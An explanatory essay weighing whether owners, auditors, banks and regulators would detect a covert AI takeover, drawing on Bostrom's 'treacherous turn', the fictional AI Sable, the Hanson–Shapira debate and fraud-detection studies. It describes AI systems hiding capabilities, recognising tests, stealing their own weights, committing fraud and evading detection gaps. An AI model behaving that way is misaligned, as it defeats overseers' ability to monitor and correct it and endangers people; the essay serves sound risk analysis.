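# Would ordinary institutions detect a covert AI takeover?

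## Covert takeover scenarios and the objection to them

A covert AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which a misaligned artificial intelligence gains decisive power over humanity while hiding that it is doing so, at least until nobody can stop it. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a takeover in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a fictional one in three chapters of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

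Skeptics reply that an AI gathering money, computers and helpers must get them from somewhere, and that many people track such things for a living. Company owners, auditors, banks, traders, competitors, reporters, regulators and security services all have other purposes, but any of them might come across an AI's activity while pursuing them. The dispute is over whether these institutions would recognize what was happening, and do so early enough to matter.

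The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes "passive" from active scenarios for losing control of AI. In passive scenarios, human control erodes because people rely on AI for so many decisions, which could happen without an AI hiding anything. A covert takeover would be an active scenario, in which an AI works to undermine control. The report lists deception, persuasion and "situational awareness", which is an AI's ability to use information about itself and its surroundings, among the capabilities the AI would need. Experts disagree on what combination or level of these capabilities would be enough.

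### Why the AI would hide

The developers of an AI weaker than humanity can shut it down or retrain it. If they would object to its goals, revealing those goals early would probably ruin its chance of reaching them. It would lose little by waiting, provided it expects to be stronger later. Yudkowsky and Soares give this motive in *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on their book's website, where they argue that an AI that can outthink people has good reason to wait and to hide its intentions until no human response could work. The argument assumes that the AI wants something that takes time to get and knows roughly what people would do if they found out, but not that it hates humans.

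In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, Bostrom calls the moment the AI stops pretending a "treacherous turn". While weak, the AI cooperates, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning. The AI may not be deceptive from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do that by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable, and it hides the idea until nobody can resist. Anyone who reviewed that AI's early record would find no deception, because the AI was not yet deceiving anyone.

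Bostrom also divides a takeover into stages. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's 2014 summary of the relevant chapter, researchers first build an AI that helps to improve itself, and the AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement. In the next stage, covert preparation, the AI forms a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes human control if it needs to. In the last stage, overt implementation, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people first to remove opposition. The takeover is easy to notice by then, but it is too late for noticing to help, so ordinary institutions would need to detect it during covert preparation, or somewhat earlier if the AI's owners see how fast it is improving.

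The order of these stages matters a great deal to the argument. Bostrom's AI begins covert preparation after its abilities have increased sharply, possibly with "superpowers" in strategy, hacking and social manipulation. He uses that word only for abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined. An auditor would have little chance against such an AI, almost by definition. A skeptic has a stronger case against this version in arguing that the abilities would not arrive so suddenly, or that somebody would catch the process before the abilities arrived.

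The reply is stronger if the hidden AI is only somewhat more capable than people, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose even then. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster and work without breaks.

Writers also differ on how long the hidden stage would last. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a superintelligence could be patient because it does not age. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) instead compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of September 1973, which came six months after Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote. Its concern is a conspiracy with few detectable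 signs, followed by a seizure of power too quick to prepare for. Institutions would have many more chances to stumble on something during a wait of decades than during one of weeks, which could end before a bank has finished querying a transaction.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates its argument with a story about a fictional AI called Sable, summarised here from SuperSummary's study guide. A company called Galvanic trains Sable and tests it overnight on hard mathematics. During the test Sable concludes that it could accomplish more outside the company's control, and it arranges for later copies of itself to share that aim. Galvanic then releases it to corporate customers. The copies on their networks begin to coordinate, steal the file of numbers that makes up the model, and set up a hidden copy on 2,000 specialised chips,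 which they obtain through some mixture of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. Galvanic releases a smaller version, Sable-mini, to the public. Over two months its copies run scams, earn wages as remote freelancers, befriend isolated people and recruit human go-betweens. Sable spends the following months sabotaging rival AI companies. Then a virus it designed spreads from an institute in San Francisco, and the authorities arrest a researcher there. The virus seems to cause a mild cold, but about a month later it gives people cancer. Sable-mini can devise treatments for individual patients, so humanity turns every available chip over to it. As workers die, robots replace them. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable makes itself superintelligent and no longer needs humans.

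For most of those three years, Sable is not a superintelligence. It has to steal, earn and persuade as any other criminal enterprise would, which makes it a fairer test of ordinary institutions than Bostrom's version. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that this scenario was deliberately chosen from among the plausible ones for being especially slow and comprehensible, and that the story could have had Sable leap straight to superintelligence.

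According to SuperSummary, they say in a coda that only the story's ending is a prediction. They compare the AI to Stockfish, a chess program whose moves a human player cannot predict but against which the player can be sure of losing. This limits what a critic gains by showing that a single episode is implausible, since the authors can reply that a real AI would have done something else. But the story can still be criticized, because any substitute for the bank fraud must also bring in money, and that money must also come from someone.

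Some of the concealment in the story would leave an institution nothing to find, including in payment or network logs. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage from the book in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, during its overnight test. It holds back because a proof would attract attention. The next morning, Galvanic's engineers are pleased with the test results.

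### The skeptical reply and its three claims

Most of what Sable does, however, gives someone a reason to investigate. Victims of theft want their money back. Whoever owns the diverted computers pays for their electricity and has customers waiting to use them. An employer who hires a remote freelancer may want to meet the person, and a rival whose training runs keep going wrong has good reason to find out why. None of them needs to suspect an AI. They pursue their own interests, largely independently, and Sable must satisfy or evade all of them for months. People would also respond if they saw one actor becoming dominant. When a participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion worried about an AI that traded its way to a large share of the world's wealth, another answered that the world would first close the stock markets permanently and make anyone who wanted shares come to the trading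 floor and sign for them on paper.

That reply runs together three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

One objection is that institutions would notice a covert takeover. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, argues that an AI's owners would notice. This is a factual claim about how well particular people detect particular things, so their record with human fraudsters and spies, and with AI systems that have already misbehaved, is directly relevant.

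The flawless-execution charge is that a covert takeover is improbable because it requires many steps in a row to go undetected. If an AI had a 95 percent chance of getting away with each step, it would get through fifty steps about 8 percent of the time, assuming that the steps are independent and that a single detection would stop the takeover. Both assumptions are disputable. But the charge can hold even if each institution is bad at detection, because even a weak detector will probably catch something if it gets enough tries.

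The unfalsifiability charge concerns the reasoning behind covert takeover scenarios, not the institutions. If a scenario's central feature is that nobody observes anything, no observation could count against it. The legal scholar John Danaher gave an early version of the charge in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). Some defenders of belief in God hold that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence of truly pointless suffering, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Danaher sees the same reasoning in Bostrom's argument that an AI could behave well in every test and reveal itself only "when the AI is strong enough that human opposition is ineffectual". Danaher had laboratory tests in mind, and the later charge extends his point to the outside world. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay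 Besiroglu, takes its title from this charge. In *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, 80,000 Hours lists the essay among the critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

A skeptic cannot make the first and third claims at full strength about the same scenario. If institutions would notice a covert takeover, then their noticing nothing is evidence that none is under way, so the scenario can be tested. The claims fit together better if the first is about an AI like Sable, which has to move money and hire people, and the third is about an AI assumed to be so capable that it hides perfectly.

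Yudkowsky and Soares have little confidence in detectors of any kind. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* they argue that even a massive effort to secure the internet and the world's DNA laboratories would almost surely fail, because a superintelligence would find a channel that nobody had thought to close. They write that the realistic time to stop a superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

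### From a trace to a response

The objection that "someone would notice" leaves out most of the steps needed to stop a covert takeover. Suppose a bookkeeper embezzles money by paying invoices from a supplier that does not exist. Each payment leaves a trace, an observable effect of the hidden activity. Someone must then notice the trace, which means seeing it and judging it abnormal, as an auditor might on finding that the supplier has no address. Attribution is harder, because a clerical error or an outside fraudster could produce similar entries, and the auditor must establish that the bookkeeper was responsible. Even then, the company needs an effective response, which here means freezing the account before she empties it.

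For a covert takeover, attribution means establishing that the trace was caused by an AI acting on its own, not by a person or an accident. An effective response is one that stops the AI in time. If a bank reversed a fraudulent transfer without knowing who sent it, Sable would lose some money, but the hidden copy would keep running.

In the story, intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks but attribute them to human hackers. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) considers this unrealistic. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Can we just pull the plug?* that the last link has already failed in real life. They say AI companies have seen their models plan to steal their own weights (the file of numbers that Sable steals) and have found reasons to dismiss each incident, for example that the model was too incompetent to succeed.

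Timing makes the last link harder still. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats, places the best time to intervene before an "intelligence explosion", when automated research rapidly increases AI capabilities. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that fast progress inside laboratories may have no immediate economic effects, so outsiders would see little of it until a company decides to deploy. A bank or a newspaper might therefore have no evidence to examine when a response would do the most good.

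Any one trace can stop the takeover only if every link between it and an effective response holds. But Sable leaves many traces, and a single one followed all the way would be enough. The strength of the objection therefore depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. Fifty investigators are a serious obstacle if each has a separate chance of reaching the right answer, but they are not much better than one if they all assume that the culprit must be human.

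The record of past detection is a biased guide to how strong the links are, because of a selection effect: it can include only detected cases. Researchers can study mostly those embezzlers who were caught, and a long list of them would look much the same whether auditors catch nearly all embezzlers or one in ten.

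## Whether an AI's owners would notice its early growth

An AI's developers can observe it more closely than anyone else who might catch it. They keep its logs, can repeat a test as often as they like, and do not need a court order to inspect it. They could also catch it before it starts acting in the outside world, while a bank or a reporter would come across it only after that.

Robin Hanson thinks an AI's owners would notice its early growth. He gave his reasons in spring 2023, first in *AI risk, again*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and then in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay for the magazine Quillette.

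### Why Hanson expects owners to notice

Hanson writes in the Quillette essay that the large organizations that supply most AIs test and monitor them in detail, because doing so is cheap and because they are liable for the damage and embarrassment an AI causes. Their customers also have reason to watch, since they are also harmed when an AI misbehaves. Everyday use keeps revealing what values an AI acts on, and testers can put it in unusual situations to learn more. Hanson grants that an AI might deceive people when it could get away with it, but he answers that humans do that too, which is why we test for deception and watch more closely when circumstances change fast.

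Testing takes time, so the argument also needs AI to improve fairly steadily. Hanson bases this on economic history. The world economy has shifted to much faster growth a few times, and he extrapolates from those shifts that the next one, probably caused by AI, would take about a decade. Liron Shapira, in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), quotes Hanson's conclusion that this is "plenty of time" for the usual testing of big computer systems to turn up problems. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson also expected intelligence to advance through many small gains.

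Hanson thinks owners would miss some of what their AIs do. He expects AIs to collect what economists call "agency rents", the gains a manager can take for himself because distant owners cannot see exactly what he is doing. He expects this especially when owners cannot follow the AIs' work. He thinks owners would limit the losses with incentives, as they do with human managers, and he says the economics literature offers no support for the idea that the rents grow with the gap in intelligence. In his view, the worst failures would look like a military coup or like managers stealing from a firm's owners, events that usually leave the rest of the world unharmed. This assumes that each AI venture is a small part of the economy and has rivals about as capable as itself.

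Hanson is most skeptical of "foom", the idea that an AI could find a way to improve itself and quickly become more powerful than everyone else combined. *What are reasonable AI fears?*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, quotes him as giving this "much less than one percent probability overall". He thinks too many unlikely things would have to happen together. The new method would have to be a very large leap, improve abilities across a wide range of tasks, and stay secret within one project. The AI would have to become an agent with goals of its own, and those goals would have to change radically as it grew. Finally, owners who "heavily test and monitor" a very profitable system would have to miss the change.

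Hanson's estimate is for foom and does not apply to every covert takeover. The story of Sable, for example, does not require an explosive leap until the end, or an AI that behaves like an agent when its makers wanted a tool. A reader in the LessWrong discussion pointed out in 2023 that AI agents already existed and that people could easily build more by calling a language model repeatedly. Companies now sell agents as products. But the story does require Galvanic, the company that trains Sable, to miss what happens during the overnight test. Of Hanson's claims, the one about owners matters most against a slower scenario like this.

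### The timing argument

Shapira, who thinks AI could well cause human extinction, answered many of Hanson's points by appealing to the AI's intelligence. Hanson had written that large organizations are in effect already "super-intelligences", and that competition between them keeps them tolerable. Shapira replied that AIs would be much more intelligent than any organization. Hanson had also written that a fast-growing AI would have enormous trouble coordinating its own parts. Shapira thought a superintelligence would find this easy.

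In a comment under the post, someone who appears to be Hanson objects that an AI becomes much more intelligent than all the others only after it has grown, so its superior intelligence cannot explain why its owners "fail to notice and control its early growth".

Bostrom's AI can fool its owners during covert preparation because it has already acquired exceptional abilities. But its owners could have been watching before it acquired them. Anyone who says the AI would outsmart its owners therefore also has to explain why they would not have noticed its growth earlier, when it could not yet fool them. This is the strongest logical point in the objection, because it does not depend on economic trends or on how good anyone's tests are.

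Suppose an AI's ability can be placed on a single scale. Let *D* be the level at which owners who inspected the AI would see something alarming, and *H* the level at which the AI could hide it from them. If the AI gains *g* between inspections, the owners get roughly (*H* − *D*)/*g* inspections that could reveal something alarming before the AI can hide it. With *D* at 40, *H* at 60 and *g* at 5, they get about four. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula makes it easier to see how a critic could dispute that the owners would notice. The critic could argue that the AI would improve enough between inspections to pass from *D* to *H* without being inspected, that owners would recognize the danger only late, or that an AI could learn to hide things early. If *H* is lower than *D*, the owners get no such inspections. A critic could also concede that the owners would notice but argue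 that they would carry on anyway.

The timing argument shows that an AI being smarter than its owners is not enough to settle whether they would notice its early growth. It does not show that they would notice, since four inspections are of little use if the inspectors look at the wrong thing. The rest of the answer has to come from facts about AI development.

### Replies that do not assume a superintelligence

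One commenter on Shapira's post argues that superintelligence isn't needed to explain owners' failure to notice an AI's early growth. The commenter writes that developers have no good way to measure the qualities that might make a model dangerous, and no "circuit-breakers" that would stop a training run when a measurement passed some threshold. Most developers, the commenter adds, do not expect a sudden jump in ability, so they might not install circuit-breakers even if they had a usable measurement.

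The commenter then supposes that one company does everything right. The circuit-breaker stops the run, and the staff test the model as it stands. The model seems fine apart from the usual problems and is noticeably better than anything before it. Management might decide to continue. If the company instead pauses to work on safety, its lead over competitors could be short, and an impatient employee could take the new design elsewhere.

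The first half of this reply answers the timing argument, since ignorance during training would raise *D* whatever the AI's intelligence. However, it was written in March 2023, and parts of it are out of date. AI companies now test for dangerous abilities and publish the results in "system cards", reports on a model's abilities and risks. Ignorance during training also ends when people start to use the model. The reply is strongest if a model can go from harmless to able to fool its owners within a single run, before anyone has examined it properly, as in Sable's overnight test.

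In the second half, the owners notice the AI's early growth but continue anyway. This is a claim about how owners would respond, and the unauthorized AI actions of 2026 are better evidence about that than a hypothetical company is.

Others in the thread argue that *g* could suddenly become very large. Shapira imagines a 100-megaton bomb falling on New York. People would estimate the damage from what is known about bombs, not from how quickly economies have changed in the past. Another comment describes how the physicist Richard Feynman prevented an accident during the Manhattan Project by pointing out that laboratories were storing too much uranium too close together. A laboratory can add uranium to a store a little at a time without incident until there is enough for a chain reaction. If AI development is like that, years of uneventful inspections would be little evidence that the next one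 will be uneventful too.

In the response, apparently also his, Hanson objects that his critics complain about his use of historical trends but offer no other basis for estimating how fast AI will improve. That seems fair. The uranium example shows that gradual additions can have a sudden effect, but not that this would happen with AI. Still, Hanson gets his figure of a decade from only a few earlier transitions, which are weak evidence of how much time testers will have. Sudden growth would answer the timing argument, but neither side has established how fast AI would grow.

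Hanson says owners would notice if an AI's goals changed radically. A reader in the LessWrong discussion objects that the goals need not change, because the AI could be misaligned before it gains its new abilities. Owners who compared its behavior this month with last month's would then find no difference.

This removes one of the assumptions from Hanson's stack, but it also gives the owners more time to notice the bad goal, which is now present while the AI is too weak to hide it. Another reader argues similarly that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was clearly aligned compared with reports of its original raw version, and thinks it possible but "somewhat unlikely" that the good behavior was all deception. The timing argument supports this view, since the weaker a model is, the less plausible it is that its good behavior is an act.

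A third possibility is an AI like Bostrom's sponsor-pleaser, which is neither aligned nor pretending to be while it is weak. Here *D* is high because the bad goal makes no visible difference until the AI is more capable. This is probably the best of the purely theoretical replies, because it explains why competent owners might miss the problem without assuming that the AI is brilliant or fast.

### Old bugs and falling revenue

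Hanson compares AIs with ordinary computer systems, which he calls very well tested. Several people in the thread dispute this, including Zachary Pruckowski, who gives two examples. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software that most of the internet used, OpenSSL, went undiscovered for about two years. Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging program Log4j, lasted about seven. The dates match his figures. The faulty version of OpenSSL came out in March 2012, and the public learned of the flaw in April 2014. Log4j 2.0 came out in July 2014, and the public learned of Log4Shell in December 2021.

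Both flaws affected companies with much to lose, including the major cloud providers. But only one or two people maintained OpenSSL, whereas Hanson pictures owners watching over a very profitable product. Pruckowski concludes that a dangerous AI might come from a small startup or an underfunded foundation, where misalignment could stay hidden for a few versions.

These cases count against Hanson's premise that ordinary testing is thorough, but not against the timing argument, which is about a system whose abilities grow while people use it. A bug of this kind stays unchanged in the code and does nothing unusual until someone exploits it, so it is more like a bad goal that has not yet affected behavior. The bugs do show that a serious fault of that sort can go unnoticed by expert users for years if it causes no symptoms.

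A later comment in the thread, again in Hanson's voice, says that almost every business tracks its revenue in great detail, so a firm losing many customers would quickly find out why. The reply is that firms often struggle to connect a change in revenue with a particular fault. Customers may find it hard to switch, have few alternatives, or care about other things more than bugs. The commenter adds that bugs get through even on payment and registration pages, which companies watch closely.

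The same commenter adds that a misaligned superintelligence would be unlikely to let revenue fall before its takeover had succeeded. This doesn't answer the timing argument, because it assumes the AI is already superintelligent, when the question is whether its owners would notice it becoming so. But a weaker version of the point holds even for an AI that isn't superintelligent. Customers pay for work done well, so a model that becomes more capable will normally bring in more money, whatever its goals are. Falling revenue would alert the owners to an AI that served customers badly, but early growth would probably raise revenue and please them.

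An AI company is trying to make its models more capable, so it will usually notice when it succeeds. But it also has to detect when a more capable model has the wrong goals, and sales figures contain almost no information about that.

### Models that recognize tests

Behavioral tests are supposed to show an AI's owners how it behaves, but they work only if the model acts in the test roughly as it would elsewhere. Recent models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model said during some tests that it thought it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals connected with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

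This bears on the timing argument more directly than any bug does. A model can recognize a test without being superintelligent. If it behaves better when it recognizes one, *H* may be much lower than Hanson's side supposes, and few or none of the owners' inspections may reveal a bad goal.

Training may have taught the model to behave well in situations that look like tests, much as a driver slows down near a speed camera, so the finding does not show that the model was hiding a plan. The developer also noticed the behavior, both from what the model wrote and from its internal signals. This supports Hanson's expectation that owners would test for deception in particular. But a model could recognize a test without writing anything about it, and researchers would then have to rely on their much less mature methods for reading its internal signals.

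### Trust earned in minor roles

If a model can recognize tests, one remedy is to watch it do real work where mistakes do little harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an AI will have to perform reliably in less important roles long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. In their view, an AI that took instructions too literally or lacked common sense would fail at that stage.

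There is evidence that organizations adopt AI slowly where errors are dangerous. In a review of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Regulators often enforce this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

In some of their own examples, too, developers missed problems. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, "went off the rails" in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not expected people to have. Google seemingly never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. A tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the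 tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already identified.

The sepsis case is good evidence for trying systems out in real use, since the hospitals exposed an error that the developer's tests had missed. But researchers could measure that error by comparing the tool's warnings with the patients who turned out to have sepsis. With a misaligned AI that is doing its job well for now, they would have nothing comparable to measure, and a longer trial would only add to its record of good work.

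Earned trust is therefore a good defense against unreliable AIs and misaligned ones that act too early. But it limits only the power that people choose to hand over. Sable can steal its first chips without anyone's trust, and people hand over the rest because its cancer treatments work.

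## Auditors, banks and the record of detected fraud

Even an AI that steals its first chips, as Sable does, has to move money or use machines that belong to someone else. Auditors look into such things every day by examining companies' accounts, and banks do so by examining their customers' payments.

### What an auditor would see

In a financial audit, an outside accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly. Nobody can check every invoice in a large company, so the auditor tests a sample. She traces selected payments back to contracts and receipts, counts some of the stock, and asks the company's banks to confirm its balances. Apart from replies from outsiders such as the banks, most of what she reads comes from the company. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) quotes the head of a large accounting firm, who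 complained that investors mistake an audit for an assurance of financial health. He described it as a check on the accuracy of the company's statements, using information the company provides.

The auditor also looks only for errors large enough to affect an investor's decisions. Accountants call such errors "material", and a common rule of thumb puts the threshold at about 5 percent of a year's pre-tax profit. Suppose an AI secretly uses 2,000 of a company's chips. If similar chips rent for $2 an hour, a year's use is worth about $35 million. For a company that earns $1 billion before tax, the threshold would be about $50 million, so the auditor could miss the whole theft and still be right that the accounts are fair. In practice she would set a lower threshold for her tests, and a small fraud can be material if a senior manager commits it.

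A lower threshold might not help, because the company's accounts correctly record that it paid for the electricity and the chips. The only problem is who used them, and financial auditors don't normally check that.

She has a better chance of detecting missing money. If an AI emptied a company's bank account and forged the ledger to hide it, the bank's reply to her would not match the ledger. But nobody audits a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, and many countries exempt small companies from audits. The United States does not require audits of most private companies. If Sable kept its money in a small new company, that company might never have an auditor.

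### What a bank would see

Banks have a legal duty to look for criminals' money. Before opening an account, a bank identifies the customer, usually by checking an official document. If the customer is a company, the bank also asks who owns or controls it. Software then compares the customer's payments with what the bank expects of such a customer and with known patterns of money laundering, such as a string of cash deposits just below a reporting limit. Employees review the resulting alerts, most of which have innocent explanations. If they find no innocent explanation, the bank sends a suspicious-activity report to a government agency and must not tell the customer.

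A bank can file a suspicious-activity report without establishing what crime the customer committed, or whether there was one, and it can often keep the account open. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023, far more than investigators can follow up. A report therefore shows that somebody noticed a trace of possible wrongdoing, while attribution and an effective response are mostly up to the police.

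The identity check is an obstacle for an AI, which has no passport. A new company might also set off an alert if it received large sums from unrelated people and spent them all on computing. But if an established AI company bought more chips, its bank would have no reason to find this odd. Banks also see only the payments that pass through them. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money have similar duties in many countries, but people can hold and send cryptocurrency without using an exchange.

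The firms that sell computing may be better placed than banks to notice a covert AI takeover. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as security and digital investigation about how outsiders could detect an AI operating beyond human control. They treat financial intelligence as a complement to other methods, and the financial signs they mention are billing anomalies and patterns in computing purchases. A cloud provider would have much more detail about both than a bank. They had no confirmed case to test their ideas on, so this is informed opinion about what might work.

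### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Human fraud offers a much longer record. In a 2010 Journal of Finance study, Dyck and colleagues examined lawsuits filed from 1996 to 2004 in which shareholders accused American companies with at least $750 million in assets of misleading them. They screened out weak cases, including those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. For each, they read about 800 news articles to work out who began the process of exposing it. The public knows Sherron Watkins as the Enron whistleblower, but the researchers credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal.

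In 64 cases the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem. The table shows who did so in the other 152. Its last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
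| The press | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The figure for short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, is partly a guess. They openly exposed only five of the frauds. The researchers credited them with 17 more because short selling had been unusually heavy just before those frauds became public.

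Banks do not appear in the table because they exposed none of the frauds. They probably noticed more than this suggests, since a bank that distrusts a client can quietly turn the client away, and a confidential report to the authorities would not show up in a newspaper.

Auditors can look inside the company, so lack of access doesn't explain why they miss fraud. Incentives seem to be part of the reason. Of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud, half lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 percent of auditors at the fraudulent companies generally and 5 percent at all large companies. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. Auditors can also improve. Their share of detections rose from 6 percent to 24 percent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals and a new auditing standard on fraud.

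Employees often discover fraud with little effort in the course of their ordinary work, but reporting it can do them serious harm. Among those who gave their names, 82 percent said they were fired, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Financial rewards seem to encourage reporting. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money the government recovers, which matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry and 14 percent elsewhere.

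Smaller frauds come to light in much the same way, except that outside auditors matter even less. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organizations they worked for. Tips uncovered 43 percent of them, internal audits 15 percent, management reviews 13 percent and external audits 2 percent. More than half of the tips came from employees and about a third from customers and suppliers. Banks supplied only 3 percent of the tips, so bank tips uncovered little more than 1 percent of all cases.

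External auditors look for misstatements large enough to be material. The median loss in these cases was $104,000, which would be too small to be material in a large company's accounts, so the 2 percent figure does not show that the auditors did their job badly. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Frauds in financial statements, which auditors do examine closely, lasted 24 months, and 5 percent of all the frauds lasted more than five years.

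Going by these figures, institutions would have a fair chance of finding something if an AI took two years to prepare. But the figures cover only frauds that somebody eventually found.

### Estimating the frauds that nobody finds

The collapse of Arthur Andersen gave researchers a way around this selection effect. The accounting firm audited about a fifth of large American public companies until its work for Enron ruined it. In late 2001, all its clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to be thorough, and reporters and short sellers were looking for similar frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares how much fraud came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies.

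Their method starts from a simple identity:

P(fraud and caught) = P(fraud) × P(caught, given fraud)

Researchers can observe only the left-hand side, the proportion of companies caught committing fraud. But suppose that Andersen's clients had been as likely as other companies to commit fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of theirs. Then P(fraud) is the same for both groups and cancels out when one divides the groups' rates:

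P(caught, given fraud, in normal times) = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate at Andersen's former clients

For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 1 percent of other companies and 3 percent of Andersen's former clients, they would normally catch about one fraud in three.

The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. It counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the scandal could not have improved the companies' behavior. The estimated chance of detection ranged from 29 percent, for securities fraud that auditors revealed, to 52 percent, for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounting. The study's best estimate is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. It also estimates that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities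 fraud in an average year.

The evidence supports the first assumption fairly well. By several measures, Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies from 1998 to 2000. When the researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the scrutiny had eased, they found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The second assumption is surely too strong. Even suspicious investigators miss some fraud, and the more they miss, the further the true chance of detection falls below a third.

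The estimated chance of detection could also be too low if some of the extra "fraud" was only borderline accounting judged strictly. A new auditor could blame Andersen for anything wrong in the old accounts, and so had little reason to let a borderline case pass. The researchers concede that they cannot prove intent, because the cases settled out of court. A third is therefore a reasonable but rough figure for the chance that fraud at a large public company is detected, and nobody knows whether it would apply to an AI.

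The comparison also shows how much suspicion matters. Exposed fraud roughly tripled, at least by the measures the researchers trust most, because people had a reason to look hard at one group of companies. Institutions with a reason to look for an AI takeover might also do much better than their ordinary record, but an AI attempting a covert takeover would try to avoid giving them that reason.

### How much criminal money the authorities seize

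The figures for laundered money look far worse. Authorities seize and freeze less than 1 percent of the world's illicit financial flows, according to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC 2011). The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, gives a more exact figure of about 0.2 percent in *Criminals May Have Laundered Almost 3% of Global GDP*.

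European estimates are a little higher. The police agency Europol estimated that EU authorities froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds a year between 2010 and 2014 and eventually confiscated 1.1 percent, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*. All of these percentages depend on rough guesses about how much criminals earn. A later EU report, quoted in Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, put seizures at 2.2 to 4.4 percent of criminal revenue, with a warning that no fully reliable data existed.

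Banks may notice much more dirty money than the roughly 1 percent that is seized, because seizure is the last step in the process. A bank may have reported a payment that the police had no time to investigate, or the money may have left the country before a court could freeze it. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often banks notice. But an unread report would do little to hinder an AI, and the figures are discouraging as evidence about effective response.

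### How Madoff's fraud lasted

Bernard Madoff's fraud shows how a trace can attract attention for years without leading to a response. Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, told his clients that he was trading shares and options for them. Investigators later found no sign that he had bought any shares for them in at least the last dozen years of the fraud. When clients withdrew money, he paid them from other clients' deposits, an arrangement known as a Ponzi scheme. By December 2008, clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

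Bernard Madoff left many traces of his fraud. His returns were implausibly steady, and the trades he claimed would have needed counterparties. Despite the size of his business, he used a three-person accounting firm with one active accountant, who later pleaded guilty and admitted he had not done proper audits. Such an auditor can be worse than none, because the signature reassures people who might otherwise ask questions.

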